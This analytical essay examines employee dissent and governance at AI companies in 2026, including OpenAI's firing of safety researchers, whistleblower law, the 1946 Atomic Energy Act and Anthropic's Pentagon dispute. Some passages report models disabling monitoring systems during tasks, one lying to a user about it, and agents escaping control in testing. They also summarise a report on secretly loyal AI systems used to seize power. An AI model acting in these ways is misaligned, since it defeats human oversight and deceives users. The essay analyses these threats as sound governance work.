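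At the end of September, Brockman told employees that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time." In the message, which Common Dreams quotes from the New York Times, he explained that the super PAC was affecting how people saw OpenAI and distracting its staff. The second $25 million would have been his own money, so backing out cost OpenAI nothing and saved the Brockmans that sum. He gave up only some of his influence over elections. Three weeks later, Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) found that Leading the Future, which had already received the Brockmans' first $25 million, was still spending millions across at least 48 congressional races.

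State legislation may matter more. OpenAI had supported a controversial Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the weeks after employees complained, it dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315, which the legislature then passed. Curi adds that OpenAI also backed an independent auditing bill in California at the last moment. A company cannot end legally required audits when it dislikes the results, so this kind of opening is harder to reverse than an invitation to an evaluator. Curi does not describe SB 315 or the California bill as giving an outsider the power to stop a release.

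### Would executives have done it anyway?

Brockman's message is the best evidence that staff caused one of these changes, because he named their unhappiness as a reason. But he was writing to those same employees and had an incentive to tell them they had been heard. His other reason, the effect on the company's reputation, could also refer to its reputation among customers or politicians. Users had started a campaign called QuitGPT to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions over Brockman's donations to Trump, according to *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy's summary of a WIRED report. Representative Greg Casar said "the pressure is working" and credited progressives, who had tried to make the super PAC's money a liability for Democrats.

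These explanations overlap. Employees had warned that the super PAC was damaging OpenAI's reputation, and outsiders' anger made the warning more persuasive. For most of the year, Brockman seems to have treated the boycott as an ordinary consequence of political activity, and he might have continued to do so without pressure from his staff. He might also have ignored his staff if there had been no boycott and the midterm elections had not been approaching.

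The state bills are weaker evidence of employee influence. Two organizations that faced the same politics as OpenAI, but had no safety researchers to lose, changed in the same direction. Build American AI, a group affiliated with Leading the Future, endorsed SB 315 after it had passed, and Leading the Future came round to the RAISE Act despite having spent millions against Bores. This suggests that political calculation was enough. But both groups may have been following OpenAI, whose president was a major donor. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, another major backer, kept arguing against state AI laws, so the comparison is inconclusive.

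OpenAI's executives also had their own reasons to support state laws. Lehane has promoted "reverse federalism", in which similar laws in a few states become the model for a national one. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. OpenAI says it bases its positions on its own technology. Even if that is true, researchers see the technology first, so they may have changed executives' minds by informing them, without threatening to leave.

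A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. Someone annoyed by that result has little reason to flatter the researchers, so the remark is fairly good evidence that they have influence. But executives could also find it convenient to say that their scientists would never accept a deal, much as softliners in a dictatorship warn the opposition about a coup. Officials in Washington may therefore hear exaggerated accounts of researchers' power.

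The most disruptive changes followed security failures. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, which the company said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Employees may have influenced how long the pauses lasted or what work the company did during them. But no letter had demanded the pauses, and the breach gave executives a strong reason to stop.

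Staff probably deserve much of the credit for Brockman's retreat, some for the timing of OpenAI's support for state bills, and little for its endorsement of pacing. This is roughly what the calculation about replacement costs predicts, since canceling a donation is easier than giving up a frontier model.

Some of the most visible protesters were also easier for a company to lose than some of their colleagues. Cerón Uribe and at least two of the other named donors worked on safety or alignment, and a company can more easily build its next model without them. Their influence depended on executives believing that colleagues who were harder to replace agreed with them. Within days of Brockman's retreat, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Wang, and its remaining staff had to reconsider how much dissent the company would tolerate.

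## How company leaders answer dissent

Leaders can answer dissent without firing anyone. They can give critics part of what they ask for, move them to other jobs, or break up their team. They can also keep objections from reaching outsiders, or let departing employees keep their shares only if they promise to stay quiet. These responses attract less attention than a dismissal, and some are hard to recognize as responses to dissent.

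### Concessions and new jobs

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal AI bill, apparently the one that Charlie Bullock criticized. According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the bill would have let the federal government halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary took a detailed case to a single court in Washington, and each order would have expired after 45 days. It would also have barred states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents. After heavy criticism online, Dario Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company promised to rewrite the part about state law.

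When Wiblin wrote, critics had won a promise of changes to the text that would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but states still would not be able to halt a model. He grants that Anthropic has reason to distrust an administration that has been hostile to it, but thinks this is an argument for leaving that power with the states. Most of the criticism he describes was public, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's own employees contributed.

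Leaders can also give a critic responsibility for what he is criticizing. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says he raised concerns inside the company that METR would get too little access for its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI approved a limited inquiry and made him METR's main technical contact. A role like that gives a critic influence but also makes him partly responsible for an arrangement he thought inadequate.

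Other moves take people away from safety work. In July 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI had moved Aleksander Madry, who ran the team that assessed its models for catastrophic risks, to a job on AI reasoning. There is no public evidence that he had dissented, and reasoning was becoming central to OpenAI's research, so this may well have been a promotion. Colleagues often can't tell whether a reassignment is a promotion or a way to get rid of a critic, which makes it attractive to a leader who does want to get rid of one.

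### Dissolving a team

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, within days of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leaving, and moved the remaining members to other groups. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. That summer, after OpenAI had disbanded the team best placed to notice a shortfall, Altman said the company would still give 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety, according to an article reposted by CapEdge.

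Teams help dissenters because members learn in ordinary meetings who agrees with them, and a manager can object on everyone's behalf. In the earlier example of ten people with rising thresholds, transferring the second most willing person would stop the revolt at one person. OpenAI may have had better reasons than weakening dissent for breaking up its team. The team had just lost both leaders, and safety researchers who sit with the people building a model can sometimes fix problems sooner than a separate group.

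### Keeping objections inside

On 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman about two OpenAI employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The letter relies on the New York Times for the executives' reply, which was that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). OpenAI's 31 August answer to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention the warnings.

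California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a similar complaint in a lawsuit filed in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the employees who had objected kept their jobs, but the officials who might have supported them did not know what to ask for.

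### Paying for silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Vox reported that the agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and that those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

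Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision for canceling vested equity, and had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published corporate documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so and had his signature on them. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, made the issue central to a letter. Altman said that summer that OpenAI had removed both the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for canceling vested equity.

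Such a clause deters employees from speaking out even if the company never enforces it. If an employee has $2 million in vested shares and sees a 10 per cent chance that the company would take them, speaking out has to be worth more than $200,000 to that employee. The ban on mentioning the clause also affected the people who stayed, who could not tell whether a former colleague had nothing to criticise or had signed. But leaders who rely on such secrecy are vulnerable to a single refusal to sign, and Kokotajlo's helped end the practice for everyone else.

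### The dismissals of October 2026

Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had worked on AI safety for years before OpenAI fired them. Balesni was a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-written by Wang, on "chain of thought", the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Researchers can read this text to see what a model is planning, and the paper urged developers to preserve that ability.

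This account comes mainly from Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about the new proposal and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

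Greenblatt also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, because METR had hired him to help read the agents' logs. Korbak communicated with him over OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he shared the worry about a race toward models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some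 of the researchers had set their chats with him to disappear.

About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

OpenAI told the press that day that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers answered on 8 October with a letter to the company's safety bodies, and OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement. Financial Express reproduces it in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but they did not say what it was. They also said that the decisions "were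 not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | It has not linked the firings to METR |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | Signal was not approved, but its use was not the only reason |
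| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked for her access to end, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. Korbak and colleagues add that the article harmed their attempt to get companies to agree on limits, which would have given them a reason not to leak. They had also heard a rumor about a shared board-level memo, but they say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

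### Weighing the two accounts

OpenAI's account is hard to test because it names no document, recipient or date. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company refers to a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations, again without details. Employers often have legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private, and OpenAI might also have to reveal the secret to explain how it got out. But outsiders then have to rely on the company's word, and many of them remember the clauses of 2024.

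The researchers know what they did and what their managers told them, but they can only infer why OpenAI fired them. Korbak believes it was because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni has sounded less sure. He says in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him wishes it had been a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

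Wiblin thinks the reasons look like pretexts, because they were weak and differed for each person even though the meetings were simultaneous. The leak investigation weakens this argument, because an inquiry that starts from one suspected outside contact would naturally reach several people at once and find different things about each. Investigators also questioned others who were apparently not fired, and OpenAI kept hundreds of employees who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", which suggests that it was not trying to punish everyone who spoke up about safety.

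Both sides may be describing the same conduct. Korbak and Balesni may have followed the norms as they understood them while the security team applied a stricter written rule. In their letter, the researchers say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. That explanation doesn't fit Wang's case well, and it would not account for a further breach that none of the researchers recognizes.

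Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Zvi notes that people still at OpenAI had made no public comment on the firings. Their silence is consistent with fear, but it might also be ordinary caution about discussing a personnel case.

An unclear rule can silence people more effectively than a strict one. Suppose a researcher gains b from a useful conversation with an evaluator and loses D if the company fires her for it, which happens with probability u. She should talk only if b > uD. If losing her job is 500 times as bad as one conversation is good, she stays silent whenever u is above 0.2 per cent. A clear rule that forbids discussing model designs puts u near zero for every other subject. If she can't tell what the rule forbids, every conversation carries a small risk. This is one reason the three asked OpenAI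 to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups.

### What has emerged since

The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep his pause on the most capable models until independent oversight exists. They sent eleven sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. One question was whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who had talked to safety groups. Their party was in the minority, so they could not compel answers.

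OpenAI signed its agreements with outside assessors on 16 November, so it did not use the firings to end such work completely, as the researchers had feared. Their other fear, that it would give auditors narrower access, looks better founded. Zvi reports that METR had proposed a broad survey but will study misbehavior in a single large training run, and that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. All three researchers agree with him that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Balesni says that during his last week he watched auditors haggle over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, and that nobody had a good answer.

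According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo's agreement also requires assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion if they are contacted by an employee the company has not approved in advance. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replies that assessors may ask to talk to more employees and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work.

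### Why talking to evaluators became the disputed line

OpenAI tolerated a good deal of dissent before October. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and that he was happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had written publicly that AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Neither man seems to have got into trouble for these statements. The reasons they say they heard concerned whom they talked to.

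One explanation is Przeworski's idea that a regime cracks when its members seek outside support. Executives can outvote, ignore or reassign a critic who argues only with colleagues. But a critic with a good channel to METR has an ally that understands the technical evidence, can publish a conclusion and does not work for the executives. Balesni's proposal would have gone further by using several companies and outside experts to limit which designs OpenAI could build. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024 over an alleged leak, had also been in contact with outsiders. He says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three external researchers.

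A commercial explanation predicts almost the same line. Companies lose secrets when people talk to outsiders, and a new model design may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. Anthropic, whose chief executive asks for more oversight, agreed in October to give METR's staff office space, hardware and access to Anthropic's internal tools. It still told its employees not to share model architectures, because the risk of a leak was too high.

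The two explanations imply different rules for conversations that contain no commercial secrets. A company that only wanted to protect its designs could forbid employees to discuss them, but still let employees talk privately with assessors about safety problems. Leaders who wanted to prevent alliances would want to know who was talking to whom, whatever the subject. Apollo's terms are closer to the second approach, but they are weak evidence of intent because a cautious lawyer might write the same rule to prevent accidental leaks.

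Whatever its purpose, the rule makes evaluators less useful to dissenters. An employee who wants to tell evaluators that her manager is hiding a problem would have to let the company know that she had approached them. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell the evaluators "what's really going on."

### What the law protects

American employers can generally fire people without giving a reason, so a dissenter needs a specific law to protect her. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, includes protections for whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would add federal protection. In the European Union, the 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and an explicit provision of the Act to that effect has applied since August 2026.

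| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors who work on AI | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
| For which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | A violation of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU law |
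| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a superior | Internal channels and public authorities; the public under certain conditions |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, a court order against the retaliation, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | National remedies, with the employer having to justify the retaliation |
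| Main gaps | Most staff, contractors, disclosures to evaluators or the press | Disclosures to evaluators or the press | Dangers that break no rule; doubtful help for staff in California |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in ways such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and report what comes through it to their directors every quarter. An older law protects other California employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a superior, but it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

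None of the American protections clearly covers a conversation with METR or Apollo, the kind of contact at issue in the firings. Evaluators are neither public authorities nor the employee's superiors. The EU directive comes closest, since it can protect public disclosure when a danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. However, a private conversation with an auditor is not obviously a public disclosure.

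The three might have a stronger claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. If Korbak sued under SB 53, he would first have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger, that he reported it to someone with authority, and that his report contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. It could no longer cite a breach of trust without explaining it, although a judge might let it present the details in private.

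Wiblin says Anthropic's draft bill would take away states' powers over safety plans, evaluations and incident reports, so it might have left SB 53's whistleblower section in place. But SB 53 protects employees who report violations of its rules on those subjects, and without those rules they would have had less to report.

### Replacing people who can refuse

All the responses described so far are for leaders who still need some of their employees. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what happens when leaders no longer need them. The report is mainly about seizing control of a country, but the first steps of its argument also apply to a company.

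The argument starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can delay, and workers can strike, so power stays somewhat dispersed even without good laws. AI that outperforms human experts would let leaders replace these people, and competition would push companies and armies to do so. Leaders would also have reasons to want AI systems that obey them in particular, including the ordinary wish to get things done.

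In their example, an AI company trains a system to replace senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. No one is plotting anything at this stage. Some engineers want the system to have ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would hurt productivity. The finished system therefore carries out unethical instructions that a human engineer might have refused or reported. The chief executive could eventually tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models could pass that loyalty on to their successors. He could then replace even the allies who had helped him.

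The effect on employees' leverage is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of a company's research that AI could continue without the staff, and s the share of staff who walk out. If everyone who remains is about equally productive, the company keeps this fraction of its output:

a + (1 − a)(1 − s)

In November 2023, about 91 per cent of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. If they had left and AI could do none of the company's work (a = 0), OpenAI would have kept only 9 per cent of its output, so the board had to take the threat seriously. The company would have kept about 55 per cent if AI could do half the work (a = 0.5), and about 91 per cent if AI could do nine-tenths of it (a = 0.9). Lower replacement costs would also weaken such a threat. If AI cut the cost of replacing a researcher from $100 million to $1 million, the unpopular decision that cost a company $50 million in the earlier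 example would cost it only $500,000.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much work would continue if the people left. The closest figure is the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, but that measures people and AI working together. If AI doubles what a good researcher can do, the company loses more when she leaves. Employees' leverage could therefore rise for a while and then fall quickly once the systems no longer need supervision.

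One strong objection to the argument is that leaders might not get the loyalty they want from AI systems. Davidson and his co-authors accept that these systems won't be slavishly loyal by default and that there will be pressure to make them follow the law. Present systems don't reliably obey anyone. The Hans India reports that OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out a task, and that in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. An executive who replaced his critics with such agents might have less control than before. Davidson and his co-authors answer that misaligned AI could still help someone take power, at least until it turned on him.

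It is also unclear how the transition could happen without employees stopping it. They would have to build and test the systems meant to replace them, and some would probably notice if those systems had a secret loyalty. But in the report's engineering example, each decision looks like ordinary management, and the engineers lose the argument before anyone does anything illegal. Secret loyalties come later, when few people are left to inspect the training.

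A company without human researchers would still need chips, electricity, capital and permission to operate, and a government could still raid its offices or cut its power. These constraints are a stronger objection to the idea that a company could seize a state than to the narrower claim about dissent, because executives can stop listening to their safety staff once the company can continue without them.

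Davidson and his co-authors want developers to bar their AI systems from helping to insert secret loyalties or evade security. They also want developers to let outsiders audit the models for secret loyalties and to share the most capable systems with several independent groups. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but not ones that a government or a contract enforces. Executives have a selfish reason to accept such limits, since any of them could be among the allies a leader replaces. Researchers who want these rules can probably get them most easily while the company still needs their help to build the systems.

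## Divisions inside governments over AI

Limits that an AI company's executives cannot remove will mostly have to come from a government, and governments are divided too. A department that buys AI for the military, an agency that tests it and a legislature may want different things from the same company. Employees who look for help outside the company have to decide which officials to approach, and some of those officials may want control for themselves. The closest historical case is the American fight over atomic energy in 1945 and 1946, when scientists who had built the bomb took a dispute with the War Department to Congress.

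### Atomic energy, 1945–46

The Army ran the Manhattan Project during the war, but only Congress could create a permanent body to replace it. Two lawyers working with the War Department drafted a bill, and on 3 October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass it. The May–Johnson bill, as it was known after its sponsors, provided for part-time commissioners and a powerful full-time administrator and deputy. Military officers could hold both full-time posts. Anyone who broke the bill's secrecy rules would risk up to ten years in prison.

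The House Military Affairs Committee planned a single day of hearings, mostly with witnesses close to the War Department, such as General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Leo Szilard and other project scientists called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that autumn that some scientists had talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

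The scientists disagreed among themselves at first. Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The debate was fiercest at Los Alamos, where many people were loyal to Oppenheimer. But by the end of October the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington, who would meet senators three times a week. Garisto (2021) points out in *December 1945* that the Army had helped make this possible by gathering researchers in a few large laboratories, which created a network of people who could telephone and telegraph each other about the bill.

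The scientists soon had allies, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions. The House committee added a second day of hearings, and Truman dropped his support for the bill before the end of November. A new Senate committee, advised by the physicist Edward Condon, spent most of November and December learning about atomic physics. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, introduced a rival bill on 20 December. The first version of his bill represented the scientists' views, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

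This fits Przeworski's account of how a regime starts to crack, because insiders who were losing an argument looked for support outside. They found a partner that already had the authority to decide. The War Department also needed a new law, so its opponents could make progress simply by delaying the bill.

### Civilian control and shared control

Truman signed an amended version of McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946.

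| | May–Johnson bill | Law of 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Part-time commissioners; officers could hold the two top full-time jobs | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
| Armed forces | Might dominate the commission | A liaison committee with a route of appeal to the president; an officer runs the weapons division |
| Plants and materials | In the commission's sole custody | The commission owns all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that produce it |
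| Heaviest penalty for disclosing secrets | Ten years in prison | Death, if the offender intended to injure the United States and a jury recommended it |
| Outside review | Almost none, according to the scientists | A joint committee of 18 members of Congress, whom the commission must keep informed |

The scientists had campaigned for civilian control, less secrecy and international control of atomic weapons. They clearly won civilian control. Groves had objected to the small military role and to civilian custody of the bombs, and he lost on both.

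It is harder to judge whether the scientists won on secrecy. The museum credits them with loosening the restrictions on sharing research, and the law did encourage publication of basic science. But in February 1946, while Congress was still debating the bill, news broke that Soviet spies in Canada had obtained atomic information. Conservatives then rewrote the section on the "dissemination" of information as a section on its "control". The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) made all information about making atomic weapons or producing fissionable material "restricted data" unless the commission decided that it was safe to publish. The FBI had to investigate people before they could see such data. The law also allowed execution, although the scientists had thought ten years in prison too harsh.

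The law also banned sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This excluded Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb. Negotiations with the Soviet Union over international control later collapsed, according to the *1945 postscript* from the US Energy Department's OSTI.

Civilian control means that the people who decide are not soldiers, while shared control means that someone outside their organization can stop them. The commissioners were civilians, but they answered to the same president as the Army did. He had the final word in their disputes with the military and could order them to hand over weapons. The Army had lost decision-making power that it could not take back alone, but much less had changed for the executive branch as a whole.

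The joint committee gained the most. Every bill on atomic energy went to it, and before licensing a commercial use, the commission had to report the use to Congress and wait 90 days while Congress was in session, which gave Congress time to pass a law against it. But the committee worked largely in secret, with information that other legislators didn't have, and its members, who had started as outsiders, gradually became more like insiders.

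The commission had to both promote atomic energy and make it safe. By the 1960s, critics were saying that its rules on radiation and reactor safety were too weak, and in the mid-1970s Congress split its work between two new agencies. So the scientists' victory over the Army did not guarantee that civilians would treat safety as the scientists had hoped.

### The American bodies that deal with AI

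The United States has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Commission for AI. Congress has not passed a broad law on the use or development of AI (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026), so several bodies use powers that lawmakers mostly wrote for other purposes.

| Body | What it can do to a developer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI testing center | Test models before release | Companies take part voluntarily |
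| Export-control officials | Force a company to suspend or delay a model | The law concerns exports, not safety in general |
| Pentagon | Cancel contracts and keep a supplier out of military work | The courts, and its own need for good models |
| Intelligence agencies | Advise the president and classify information | Oversight that is itself mostly secret |
| White House | Coordinate the agencies and negotiate voluntary accords | Needs a law for many binding rules |
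| Congress | Write binding rules, hold hearings, control budgets | Has not agreed on a broad law |
| States | Require safety plans or audits, and sue | Congress could override them |

In these bodies, the division between open and secretive officials does not closely match the division between civilians and soldiers. Export controls are a civilian power, but the administration used them against Anthropic and OpenAI without giving anyone outside the executive branch a say. Former security officials have supported a company in its dispute with the Pentagon.

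Officials also struggle to tell whom to bargain with. According to Curi, policymakers in Washington are frustrated that AI companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. A White House official told her that OpenAI had been an incredible partner, but another of her sources complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. These accounts may differ only because one was an official answer and the other a private complaint. Still, an official who reaches a deal with a chief executive can't be sure that the company's best researchers will accept it, just as Zhao Ziyang couldn't be sure in 1989 that the students would go home.

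### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

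The talks failed, and the dispute became public in February 2026, when President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. Dario Amodei refused to give up the two limits. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March. The designation allowed the government to stop contractors from using Anthropic's products. This put Anthropic's business with all of those contractors at risk, while losing its own contract would have meant losing only one customer.

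The government based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in the first, the federal district court in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the designation under a military procurement law was "illegal and baseless" and the government's conduct "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She concluded that officials acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an American news report copied by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva.

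Anthropic lost in the second court. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority. Their argument went roughly as follows:

1. The law applies to a supplier that might "manipulate" a product on which the government depends.
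2. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and could send out updates that make it refuse more.
3. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Claude would refuse military work that it considered lawful and necessary.
4. Anthropic's good intentions make no difference, because the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

The quotation in the last step comes from ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, rejected the first step. Formosa Deportiva reports her view that the government may not blacklist a contractor merely because the contractor enforces its own limits openly and honestly.

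The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the two laws use different words. That reconciles the rulings on what the laws mean, but hardly on why the government acted. Lin thought officials were punishing Anthropic for speaking out. The majority found no causal connection between the company's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. The statements and the negotiations are hard to separate, since Anthropic publicly defended the same limits it was refusing to negotiate away.

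Some facts weaken the government's case. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could still manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government, once it was delivered. Anthropic had already resolved the refusals that the court cited. The government also kept using ClaudeGov after the designation, which is odd if the danger was urgent. The court, however, described this use as limited and noted that the Iran War had begun within days of the dispute. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer openly criticizes the ruling, but its clients include companies that would like to keep using Claude. The Pentagon's underlying worry is still reasonable, because an army that relies on a model in wartime needs to know in advance what the model will refuse to do.

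The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Civilian agencies can still use Claude. Contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it and stop if the department tells them to.

### The effect on other companies

In the earlier example of two companies that each prefer to refuse a military demand if the other does, a company refuses when it thinks its rival's chance of refusing, r, is above one half. Suppose the government now imposes a penalty c on any company that refuses. Refusing is worth 1 + 3r − c, and accepting is still worth 2 + r, so the company refuses only if

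r > (1 + c) / 2

If c is 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.75. If c is 1 or more, the company gives in even when it is certain its rival will refuse.

The government might not be able to punish everyone, though, because blacklisting every leading developer would leave the Pentagon with no good models. If it punishes only a company that refuses alone, the threshold is (1 + c) / (2 + c), which is two-thirds when c is 1 and stays below 1 however large the penalty is. The companies can therefore still refuse together, but each has to be more confident that the other will refuse. The payoffs are invented, but they show why a designation aimed at one company can change what its competitors are willing to say.

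Anthropic makes a similar argument to the court, saying the decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises the same concern about ordinary suppliers, asking whether a logistics company that won't send its employees into a war zone without protection would count as a supply chain risk.

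The majority's reasoning may also affect safety staff, whose normal work includes training models to refuse harmful requests. If the ability to build in refusals is enough to make a company a risk, executives who want military contracts have a new reason to overrule safety staff.

### The part that employees played

Employees of Google and OpenAI signed their open letter supporting Anthropic as the dispute became public. Inside Anthropic, researchers later complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, according to Curi, who doesn't identify them or say what they objected to. Amodei had already refused the Pentagon's terms, so staff probably did not cause the break, but they may have limited what he could offer to end it.

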